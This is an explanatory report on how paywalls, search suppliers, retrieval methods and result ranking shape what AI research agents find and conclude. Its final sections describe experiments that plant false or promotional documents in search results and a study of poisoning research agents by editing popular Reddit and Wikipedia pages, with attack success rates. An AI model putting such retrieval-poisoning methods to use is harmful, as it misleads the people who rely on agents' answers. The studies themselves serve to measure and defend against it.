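In the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), American academics Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argue that literature reviews written by AI have a "missing middle". As Al Kalbani and colleagues describe it, such reviews cite a few founding works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers since 2023, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blame publishers' paywalls. According to Academica's summary, *Gen AI's production of "missing-middle" literature reviews harms research*, they say that a review with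 this gap can't show how its field developed and so is a poor foundation for further research.

The Spanish-plume test partly supports this. In the first search, the five tools together found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onwards (78%), but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). They found two of the four from before 1995, but four articles are too few to show whether coverage is better for the oldest work, as it would have to be if the gap is in the middle.

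Counting everything from before 2000 as old gives the paired test more old articles, and their coverage shows no sign of a recovery. Without a login, Codex found 28% of the articles from before 2000, 37% of those from 2000 to 2019 and 59% of the later ones. Claude Code found 6%, 9% and 33%. Coverage declined with the age of the article, as one would expect if paywalls and scans were responsible.

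Fame may explain why finished reviews can still have a middle gap. Of the four articles from before 1995, the tools found the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism and the 1986 paper that popularised the name, but missed two less important ones. If access filters remove most of the older literature and a few classics get through because they are widely cited, the result will look much like the pattern Poe and Dryer describe.

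An agent without a university login can still learn some of what a classic paywalled paper says, because open-access articles that cite it usually restate some of its content. Hook measured how common such citations are. Of all articles from 2000, 11% are open access, and another 45% are paywalled but cited by at least one open-access article. For 2020, the figures are 52% and 27%. The median time until a paywalled article's first open-access citation also fell, from 13 years for articles from 1990 to one year for those from 2020.

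These figures are an upper limit on what an agent could learn second-hand, because Hook assumes that one citation is enough to convey an article's result, but a citation may convey very little. Hook traced the open-access citations of a physics paper from 2000 that reported a new composite material. The early ones described the material and said that others disputed the interpretation, but left out the frequency band and the exact geometry. Two later ones wrongly credited the paper with demonstrating negative refraction, which a separate paper reported the following year. An agent that knew the paper only from such citations could repeat the error and cite two sources for it.

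Hook may also understate what browsing agents can read. It measures what machines may lawfully mine, so it counts articles that are free to read but carry no open licence as closed. Including them raises the free share of all articles since 1945 from 30% to 40%, and an agent can open many of them unless the site blocks bots.

### Open-access papers in AI-written references

AI models cite an unusually large share of open-access papers, but paywalls encountered during a search are not always the reason. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references without letting them search. About 40,500 of the nearly 70,000 references matched real publications. Depending on the model, 77–92% of these were open access, compared with a typical 50–55% of the published literature. Since the models answered from memory, the skew must have come from their training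 or from how they selected among the papers they remembered.

Fame probably explains part of the gap. The median matched reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, whereas the norm in these fields is 50 to 100. If famous papers are more likely to have a free copy, a model that favours them will favour open papers too. A fairer comparison would use papers of similar age and prominence.

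The field also matters. Naser could not match 27% of the references on language processing and AI to a real publication, compared with 50% of those on structural engineering. Naser attributes this to engineers publishing mainly in subscription journals, which means there is less about their work online for a model to learn from. This could also weaken a browsing agent's searches, because the agent will have more trouble searching for authors and terms it has never seen.

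There is less evidence about tools that do search. In *Deep research and open access*, Wheeler sorted the 77 sources in a Gemini Deep Research report on stress among police officers. Half were open peer-reviewed papers, 30% were open reports from think tanks and government bodies, and 13% were papers for which Gemini had apparently accessed only the abstract. Almost none came from the major criminology journals. This is only one report, and Wheeler did not know the subject well, so those journals may have published little of relevance.

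In Wheeler's second example, ChatGPT consulted 32 web pages for a report on gunshot detection systems. Three were on the personal website of one researcher who posts free copies of his papers there, and only two were on the websites of academic journals. If that researcher's findings differ from those of colleagues who don't post their papers, the report would lean towards his.

The design of Asta, the tool that gave different references when asked again, creates a similar imbalance. According to Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, it can search about 108 million abstracts but the full text of only about 12 million papers, all open access. For each of their ten questions, it retrieved about 250 passages from the open papers and about 11 abstracts. Asta can therefore use an open paper's methods, limitations and secondary results, but only the abstract of a closed one. Across all users' questions, Asta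 draws most on arXiv, an archive of free preprints, and the open-access journal *PLoS ONE*.

Paywalls may not explain every paper that a research tool misses. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) repeated the searches for four health reviews with Elicit, another research tool, which searches the large academic database Semantic Scholar. Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches.

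Elicit left out 125 studies that the original reviews had included. It found 34 of these but rejected them, often because it could not determine whether they met the criteria. Another 15 were not in Semantic Scholar. The remaining 76 were in the database but did not appear in Elicit's results, and 51 of those were open access. Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit's searching caused more of the omissions than its access did. That seems right for most of the omissions, but they don't report what share of the studies Elicit found was open access, which would show whether its results favoured open papers.

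All 22 indexed studies on physical activity that Elicit failed to retrieve were open access, so paywalls can't explain those losses. On breast reconstruction, 14 of the 21 it failed to retrieve were closed access. Paywalls may matter more in surgery, but these numbers are too small to settle it.

### Whether paywalled papers reach different conclusions

Losing half of a literature biases an answer only if the lost half differs from the rest. No study appears to have compared the conclusions of open and paywalled papers on the same questions. Researchers have mostly compared their citation counts. Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman (2021), in *Is the open access citation advantage real?*, reviewed 134 such studies, of which 64 confirmed that open papers receive more citations. Citation counts help show which papers people notice, but they don't show whether a paywalled trial is more or less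 likely than an open one to find that a drug works.

Medical researchers have studied the related problem of leaving out trials that never appeared as full articles. A review of that work, *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, found that the effect on pooled trial results was unclear. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to paywalls, because researchers may leave a trial unpublished due to a disappointing result, whereas a journal's paywall usually covers all of its articles, whatever their results.

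Paywalls could still be indirectly related to what papers conclude. The most obvious link is age, because older papers are much more likely to be paywalled. If a treatment looked promising in early trials and disappointing in later ones, an agent that reads mainly recent papers would be more pessimistic than one that reads the full record, and possibly closer to the truth. The cost of publishing open access is another link. *The hidden cost of open access* (2025), a South African commentary, points out that a single open-access fee can take up a large part of a student's yearly support. Findings from poorer countries may therefore be harder for an agent to access, which would matter most for questions whose answers vary by country.

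An existing method could measure this effect. *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* (Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues, 2016) examined how the pooled results of 129 medical reviews could have changed if the reviewers had searched fewer databases. Anyone could repeat the analysis using only the open-access studies in each review. This would show, by field, how far paywalls shift the evidence itself, and would not require an AI model.

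### Syntheses written from the full set

The Spanish-plume study measures coverage loss, but it doesn't show whether the login would have changed an agent's conclusions. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools to write a synthesis of the literature. Codex and Claude Code took part again, along with Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents that the user uploads. Each tool was given PDFs of all 102 articles and forbidden to use the web, so none wrote a synthesis from only the articles it had found.

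The syntheses do help explain the skew towards recent work in the searches. When Codex had access to every article, it cited 27, and their median publication year was 2012, compared with 2015 for the whole set. It cited seven of the eight informative articles from before 2020, but only two of the six later ones. Codex evidently has no general preference for new articles, so its search without a login probably found few old ones because of limited access. The cause is less clear for Claude Code, because the newer the articles were, the larger the share it cited.

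The tools also made many errors with full access. When they classified the articles before writing their syntheses, all three recognised the 18 substantial ones but also classed 40–79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, found the texts largely accurate but short on insight. All three tools overstated the agreement in the literature, although the prompt included an instruction not to claim a consensus without evidence.

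One of the errors is about what "Spanish plume" means. The term was defined in 1968 as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles use it for warm, moist air. One synthesis repeated their mistake even though its author had the 1968 paper. An agent that sees mainly recent articles might be more likely to make the same mistake. The researchers could test this by giving Codex only the 42 articles it found without a login, then the 82 it found with one, and asking each time what the Spanish plume is.

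## Which search engine the agent is given

The choice between Google Scholar and Web of Science largely determined how much of the "Spanish plume" literature a search could find. What an agent can find on the open web similarly depends on its search index, which the company that makes the agent usually chooses. The company can build its own search service, or buy or license results from another firm.

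### Where the search results come from

Building an index of the whole web is expensive, so many developers pay for access to an existing one through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Some suppliers are resellers. Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily* reports that Tavily sells search to agent developers but does not own the underlying index. SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. Its customers include Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). A decision by Microsoft or Google can therefore change what many agents find, including agents whose developers have no contract with either company.

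On 12 May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would close its Bing Search APIs to new and existing customers on 11 August. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that larger customers such as DuckDuckGo would be unaffected. Microsoft directed the others to Grounding with Bing Search, a feature of its agent-building platform. According to PPC Land (2025), this feature cost 40% to 483% more. A small developer therefore had to pay more or move to a supplier that might use a different index.

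A month later, on 14 September, Google stopped letting software request 100 results at once. Collecting the top 100 now takes ten requests of ten results each (PPC Land, 2025). If a reseller saved money by passing on only the first ten results, its customers' agents would not see any page ranked below tenth.

Google has also tried to stop resellers in court, suing SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim over ordinary search results for good. She ruled that Google had not plausibly alleged that the copyright owners whose content appears in the results had authorized its anti-scraping system, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

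Google then added licensing terms to its complaint, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*. On 9 November the judge dismissed the remaining claims but gave Google 21 days to amend the complaint again, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. After these rulings, resellers could still provide access to Google's index. A win for Google could have ended that access for agents that depend on SerpApi.

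### Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations

It is hard to show that a change in the supply of search results altered what AI tools cite. Silverback Strategies' *How a Google URL Parameter Wiped out $3B in Reddit’s Valuation* reports that, according to the bank RBC Capital, ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell suddenly at the same time as Google ended 100-result requests. The two events would be connected if ChatGPT was getting Google results through a reseller and Reddit's pages often ranked below tenth place. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

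A later fall is better documented, but its cause is also unknown. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks which sources AI tools cite. Reddit's average share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August 2026 to 0.52% in the days after 14 August. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in its AI Mode. Promptwatch suspects that ChatGPT began selecting sources differently, but it can't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

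An agent that stops finding Reddit posts could judge products too favourably, because owners may report faults there that manufacturers and professional reviewers leave out. Promptwatch counted citations, so its figures don't show whether ChatGPT's recommendations changed.

### How much source lists overlap

Researchers usually compare two lists of sources by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of pages that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. If one engine returns pages A, B, C, D and E, and another returns D, E, F, G and H, they share two of eight distinct pages, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no pages in common to 1 for identical lists.

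A difference in length between the two result lists lowers the overlap score. If one engine returns four pages and another returns the same four plus six more, the overlap is 0.4. Tannenbaum (2026) checks for this in *Scoring With the Engine* by dividing the number of shared pages by the length of the shorter list, which gives 1 in this example.

The largest comparison is *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026). On 7 and 8 December 2025, the researchers sent 11,500 queries, including real searches, shopping questions and debate topics, to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google search turned on. They also collected any AI Overview that Google displayed. All three products returned sources for 7,439 of the queries. The researchers ran a sample of 100 queries twice to measure how much each product's sources vary by chance.

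| Comparison | Average Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Google Search and AI Overviews | 0.18 |
| Google Search and Gemini | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Google Search, same query twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 |

Each product returned about nine or ten sources per query, so an overlap of 0.18 means that two lists of nine typically share fewer than three pages. Random variation can't explain this, because even Gemini's source lists overlapped much more with each other across repeated runs than with the other two products' lists. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped least, although both use Gemini models and Google's search, so using the same company's search doesn't guarantee the same evidence. How a product words its searches and selects from the results must also matter a great deal.

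Changing the search company matters at least as much. For 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues compared ordinary results from Google and Bing using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. The score was 0.14 between Google and Bing. In the main comparison, it was 0.23 between Google Search and AI Overviews and 0.21 between Google Search and Gemini. A developer who moved from Bing to a Google reseller in August 2025 would probably have given the agent a largely different set of sources.

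Some of the differences were systematic. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that Google Search and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries, including the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times, *Nature* and Wiley. All 21 block Google-Extended, the name that sites list in robots.txt to opt out of Gemini. This supports the most likely explanation for the BBC's absence from Gemini in IPPR's audit.

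AI Overviews were also less likely than Google Search to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even after the researchers allowed for the sites' popularity and subject. Google says the block doesn't affect AI Overviews, so the cause is unclear.

The sources shifted towards less popular sites. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of Google Search's sources and about 28% of Gemini's. On questions about American politicians, Media Bias/Fact Check gave medium or low credibility ratings to 10.6% of the sources from Google Search, 11.4% from AI Overviews and 15.0% from Gemini. Only about half of the sources had ratings, so these figures are weak evidence of worse answers.

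Overlap is especially low for shopping. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, put 1,000 requests such as "Best reviewed airlines this season" to four AI tools and compared the websites they cited with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity. For more than half the requests, GPT-4o cited no website from Google's top ten. Tannenbaum's test of four AI search products found an average overlap between exact pages of below 0.01, but it used only 15 prompts, all about one kind of marketing software.

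The types of source also differed. On 300 questions about consumer electronics, social media and forums made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. These figures compare Google's full results with the pages the AI tools chose to cite, so the gap can't be attributed to the search index alone.

### Whether different sources lead to different answers

Different sources can give the same answer, as the Guardian and the BBC would for a football score. Overlap in sources therefore measures how much the evidence changed, but not whether the new evidence disagreed with the old.

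In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) directly compared the content that Google Search and five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity returned for 4,706 queries. For each query, a language model listed the main concepts that appeared across the outputs, and the researchers measured what share of them each system covered. Google's first ten results covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%, but the AI systems used quite different sources. On average, 53% of the websites that AI Overviews used were absent from Google's top ten results, and 27% were absent from its top 100.

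However, answers with similar totals can differ in content. On average, each AI system shared only 60–68% of its concepts with Google Search for a given query. Agreement was lowest for vague queries such as "what is an example of inequality?", which different systems interpreted differently. The measure also counts only the topics in an answer, not the claims made about them. An answer that calls a drug's side effects rare and one that calls them common would both cover the concept "side effects".

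Some of the similarity also comes from what the models learned in training. GPT-4o with optional search had the lowest coverage and typically cited no pages, yet it still covered 71% of the concepts. On trending news topics, its coverage fell to 51%, compared with 67% for Google Search. It described the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive when people were searching for his cause of death. The choice of search engine probably matters more for recent events because the model did not learn about them in training.

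Agents also seem to depend more on their search results when the subject is obscure. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank products and services from a set of search extracts, then repeated the request with the names of two candidates swapped throughout the extracts. The swap moved each item in the ranking by an average of 2.6 places for well-known products and 4.6 places for niche ones. The choice of search engine therefore matters more when an agent compares family law firms in Toronto than when it compares popular cars.

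Differences between two engines' answers can also be due to chance. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that could be answered yes, no or neither, and repeated them five minutes later with the models' randomness set to its minimum where possible. Depending on the system, 9–27% of the verdicts changed. In AI Overviews, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes. A single disagreement between agents that use Google and Bing therefore proves little, and a fair comparison would need several runs with each engine.

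### The same documents with a different search method

Live search engines differ in their indexes, ranking and extracts, so comparing them can't show which difference changed an agent's answers. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test in which only the search method varies. It uses 830 questions from BrowseComp, whose short answers are deliberately hard to find, and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Human annotators confirmed that the collection contains all the evidence needed to answer the questions. It also includes many pages on similar subjects that don't help.

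The researchers compared two ways of searching the documents. BM25, a standard keyword search method, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a model that converts queries and documents into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the search returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. With both methods, the agent received the openings of five documents per search.

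| Model | Correct with keyword search | Correct with the embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |

GPT-5 found 62% of the evidence documents with keyword search and 79% with the embedding model, so coverage loss fell from 38% to 21%. Every document was in the index both times. An agent can miss an indexed page because the search method never ranks it high enough.

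Most of the failures came from searching rather than reading. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. Poor search also left it badly overconfident. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 69% with keyword search and 55% with the embedding model. GPT-5's error was much smaller and also fell with the embedding model, while o3's rose slightly.

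These results can't be applied directly to commercial search engines, which combine many methods. Each question has a single correct answer, so the test shows that weaker search causes more errors, but not whether those errors lean in any direction. The test also leaves out most of the usual barriers on the web. The researchers dropped 137 questions that had at least one supporting page their software could not download, in some cases because the address was invented.

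### Why keyword search won another test

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found the opposite ranking with scientific papers. They built collections of up to 50,000 open-access papers in each of four fields and wrote 1,200 questions. Half asked the agent to identify one paper from clues such as its number of authors, a result in one of its figures and the references it shared with another paper. The other half asked for background reading on a research topic. They used DR Tulu, an open research agent, which received ten papers per search.

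| Search method | Identified the right paper | Recall of background reading |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 81.2% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B (embedding model) | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR (embedding model) | 49.3% | 26.2% |

Hu and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between the agent's queries and the search tool. Developers train embedding models on queries in ordinary language, but DR Tulu tended to write strings of keywords, such as "RetinaQA knowledge base question answering ACL", which BM25 handles well. In one example, ReasonIR gave too much weight to the phrase "physics-informed" and returned the wrong papers with that phrase in their titles. The agent then repeated the phrase in later searches, which returned more papers of the same kind.

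The wording of queries can't be the whole explanation, because another agent, Search-R1, writes its queries in ordinary language in both tests, yet a different search method worked better in each. On BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 9.4% of questions correctly with ReasonIR and 3.9% with BM25. On Sage's paper-identification questions, it scored 12.9% with ReasonIR and 35.0% with BM25.

Differences in the documents and questions probably explain much of the reversal. Sage's papers are about twice as long as the BrowseComp-Plus documents, and their evidence is more scattered. An embedding model has to compress a whole paper into one list of numbers, which can lose a detail that appears late in the paper. In BrowseComp-Plus, the answer often appears near the start, and the embedding model covered only the first 4,096 tokens of each document. Sage's questions also quote the exact titles of related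 papers, which helps search methods that match words.

No single search method is therefore best for every agent and question. If a developer tests an agent on news articles and then uses it to search legal judgments or scientific papers, the agent could miss evidence even though its permissions have not changed.

Sage also gives a rough indication of how much the index itself matters. DR Tulu identified 42.0% of the papers through ordinary web search and 75.8% when it used BM25, with five results per search, on a collection certain to contain them. Index coverage alone must account for less than 34 points of the gain, because the collection was also smaller and had far fewer wrong papers to sort through.

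### Results from 2026

Newer agents do much better on BrowseComp-Plus, but their results still depend on how they search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the questions correctly when it searched the raw files with ordinary command-line tools, such as a program that finds every line containing an exact phrase. It answered 69.0% correctly when it used the Qwen3 embedding model. The improvement came more from locating the useful lines inside documents than from finding more of the right documents. An agent can search this way only in files it already has, so on the open web it still needs somebody's index to find them.

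Even with the same index, the software around a model can change the result. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (November 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with three such programs, which searched the same index of passages but differed in how they ranked the passages and how much text they passed to the model. GPT-5.4 answered 84.7%, 91.5% or 94.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, depending on the program. A smaller agent scored 80.1% with the best program and 4.6% with no search tools, so memory contributes very little on questions this obscure.

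The gap widened when the researchers used a collection of 553 million web documents, closer in scale to a real search index. GPT-5.4 scored between 50.9% and 68.4%. That test had only 57 questions, so the difference is ten answers, and its exact size is uncertain.

The best program found only 20.4% of the relevant documents in the larger collection, yet GPT-5.4 answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly. Many of the documents repeat the same facts, so an agent often needs only one of them. For such questions, missing documents does much less harm than the share missed would suggest.

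## One misleading page at the top of the results

When many pages state the correct fact, this helps an agent only if it reaches one of them before it settles on a false page. Two experiments tested this with invented facts, so the researchers knew the right answer to every question and the models could not answer from memory.

### A false article in an invented web

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to write four imaginary webs with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43% of them unreliable by design. They wrote questions about these webs and dropped any that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587. Each search gave the agent ten titles with snippets, and it could open any article in full. It had up to 100 rounds, and its instructions were to be sceptical and compare sources.

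The researchers asked each model each question ten times under two conditions. In one, the search tool ranked articles by relevance. In the other, they added one article with a detailed but false answer and placed it at the top of the first list of results. All the true articles remained available.

One question asked for the maximum penalty under an imaginary law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist and called $2.5 million a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

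Across all the questions, the false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1 and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with or without the article. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results are for an older generation.

The agents gave little sign that anything was wrong. GPT-5 made about as many tool calls per question with the false article (6.61 on average) as without it (6.45), although it could have made many more. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a user could not have relied on that confidence to spot the bad answers.

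People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. This shows that the questions were answerable, but the comparison with the models is weak because it covers only 50 questions from one world. Participants also apparently saw each question in both conditions, so their first attempt may have helped with the second.

The experiment also can't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from the false article's top position and how much from its presence alone. Shah and Ozgur never placed the article lower in the list, and the standard condition did not include it.

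A misleading page can do a lot of harm just by being searchable, even to newer models. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one false document to a searchable collection for each of 100 tasks, without fixing its rank. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. GPT-5.4 also stopped sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found at least one true record in every task, but the share of tasks in which it found a complete set fell from 45% to 16%.

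The false document had an unfair advantage in that test because it stated its answer outright, while the agent had to piece the true answer together from several records. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%.

### Swapping two search results

Isolating the effect of rank requires using the same documents in the two conditions. Xiao and Yu (2026) did this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, which tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 200 tiny invented worlds, each with at most a few dozen documents. The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long. In each world, three documents supported the right answer, two supported a wrong one, and the rest were irrelevant.

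The agent's first search always returned the same three documents: one right, one wrong and one irrelevant. Only the order of the right and wrong documents changed. The agent had three tool calls, and each search or document it opened used one. After one search, it could open two documents before it had to answer.

One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The right answer was Ines Ashdown, and the wrong answer was Maren Morrow. Each nine-word snippet ended with the director's first name, so the agent could see from the search results that the sources disagreed. In one recorded run, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened both documents, reported the conflict and declined to choose between the two answers.

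The researchers measured how much more often each model gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. They also ran a version without search, in which the prompt contained all five relevant documents in full and only the first position was fixed.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers when searching (points) | Rise with all the evidence supplied (points) | Declined to choose when searching |
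|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The order of two results clearly changed the answers of nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses to show even the direction of the effect. With all the evidence supplied, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect only for Qwen3-Next.

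A model can show a small effect from document order without judging the evidence well. GLM-5 showed the smallest effect, but it declined to choose in 89% of runs, which left few answers that the order could change. When the wrong document came first, most of the answers it did give were wrong.

### Why rank matters more during a search

The contrast suggests that rank has most of its effect while the agent is deciding what to read. Xiao and Yu warn, however, that their two conditions differ in more than order. The version without search gave the models full text instead of snippets, removed the effort of opening a document and included evidence that a searching agent might never find. It also reshuffled the remaining documents each time. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences mattered.

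The number of sources supporting each answer may explain much of the result. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has one source for each answer and no calls left, so it may have little to go on except their position in the results. A model that receives all five documents sees three sources for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it can answer correctly by following the majority, whatever order the documents are in. The experiment did not test this explanation.

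When the prompt contained all the evidence, wrong answers were also too rare for document order to have much effect. GLM-5 gave no wrong answers in 400 runs, but it declined to choose in 140 of the 200 runs where a wrong document came first and in 127 of the 200 where a right one did. *DRNOISE* found a similar contrast between full evidence and search on harder tasks. GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 questions correctly when the prompt contained all the records and the false document, compared with 12 when it had to search.

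Snippets probably contribute because they let an agent form an answer before it opens a page. Agents also rely on them heavily in real search. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 100 hard questions with three commercial search services. Depending on the service, the agent made 2.3 to 2.7 searches per question but tried to open only 1.0 to 1.3 pages. It saw about 95% of the results only as snippets. Real snippets are usually longer than nine words, though, so they may give an agent a better basis for choosing what to open.

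A comparison of Xiao and Yu's test with an earlier version suggests that a tight limit on tool calls can make some agents much more sensitive to rank. In the earlier version, an agent could exceed the limit of three calls by sending several at once. Opus 5's order effect was 7.0 points in that version and 36.0 points after the researchers began to count every call. Most of the other models changed much less, perhaps because they rarely sent calls together.

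Agents often stop before reaching the limit, so removing it would not solve the problem. Shah and Ozgur allowed 100 rounds, but GPT-4o could still answer after one search and one article. More searching doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

### Errors after opening the right page

An agent can go wrong because it never opens the right page, or because it opens the page and still chooses the wrong answer. Only the first error comes from limited access. Xiao and Yu could separate the two by looking at the runs in which the wrong document came first in the search results.

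| Model | Runs in which it opened a right document | Wrong answers in those runs | Wrong answers in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 200 | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175 of 199 | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next | 159 of 200 | 22% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 of 200 | 66% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 of 200 | 69% | 29% |

Opus 5 made errors only in runs where it had not opened a correct document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened one in nearly every run and still gave the wrong answer in about two thirds of them. Opening more pages might therefore help Opus 5 a lot, but would probably help Sol less.

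These percentages don't prove that opening a page prevents errors, because the models chose what to open. An agent that opens the second result may already be less likely to accept the first. The count of wrong answers also includes a few that mentioned the wrong name without giving it as the answer. Removing the identified cases lowered Opus 5's error rate without a right document from 43% to 37%.

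*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) also found that agents neglect evidence they already have. When four models found a passage that supported the right answer, they used it within three rounds between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time. These figures count only use visible in the model's reasoning or answer, so they may miss some.

Agents may not read even an accurate page at the top of the results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested agents on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection that other researchers used to compare search methods. They put a page containing the answer first in the results, but the agents often didn't open it. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage in the prompt, accuracy was higher than with a neutral passage, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron.

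Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs, it already had the decisive passage but kept searching until it reached its limit, without answering. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the exact gains are uncertain, but they do show that a good search ranking can't help an agent that doesn't open the page or doesn't stop to answer.

### Whether rank matters as much in real search

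Xiao and Yu's worlds leave out most of what helps a reader judge a source. A 17-word document by an unknown author has no reputation and contains little to check. The articles in *Synthetic Web* are longer and come from sites of varying quality, but the researchers wrote each false article to fit its question. In both experiments, the wrong page was about as relevant to its question as a page can be.

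Experiments with real search results have found much weaker rank effects. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, inserted false documents among the results that two open-source research agents received for 100 tasks. Each agent ran with three models. On average, 66.2% of the reports reached the false conclusion when the documents came first in the list, and 64.5% did when they came last. The presence of false documents mattered far more than their rank. No report reached the false conclusion without them, but 54.7% did when a single one was inserted.

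Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, using manipulated pages that promoted a product or service. In the one model they tested for it, rank had no significant effect, but several apparently independent sources were more persuasive than one. Where it could, their search tool returned a page's text with the search result, so the agent did not have to choose which pages to open. Rank may matter most when an agent reads only part of the list, and much less when it receives the whole list as text.

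Timing could also reconcile these findings. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, compared with 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report, perhaps because later research could contradict the early documents. Xiao and Yu's agents had only three tool calls, so the first search results were close to the last evidence they saw, and they had little chance to correct an early mistake. A quick answer from a chatbot probably resembles Xiao and Yu's test more closely than a long research report does.

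On the real web, a page's influence also depends on how many searches return it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that, for many common topics, research agents kept going back to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In simulated attacks, 38–51% of the reports on a topic cited a short addition to one of these pages. An error on such a page could affect answers to many questions.

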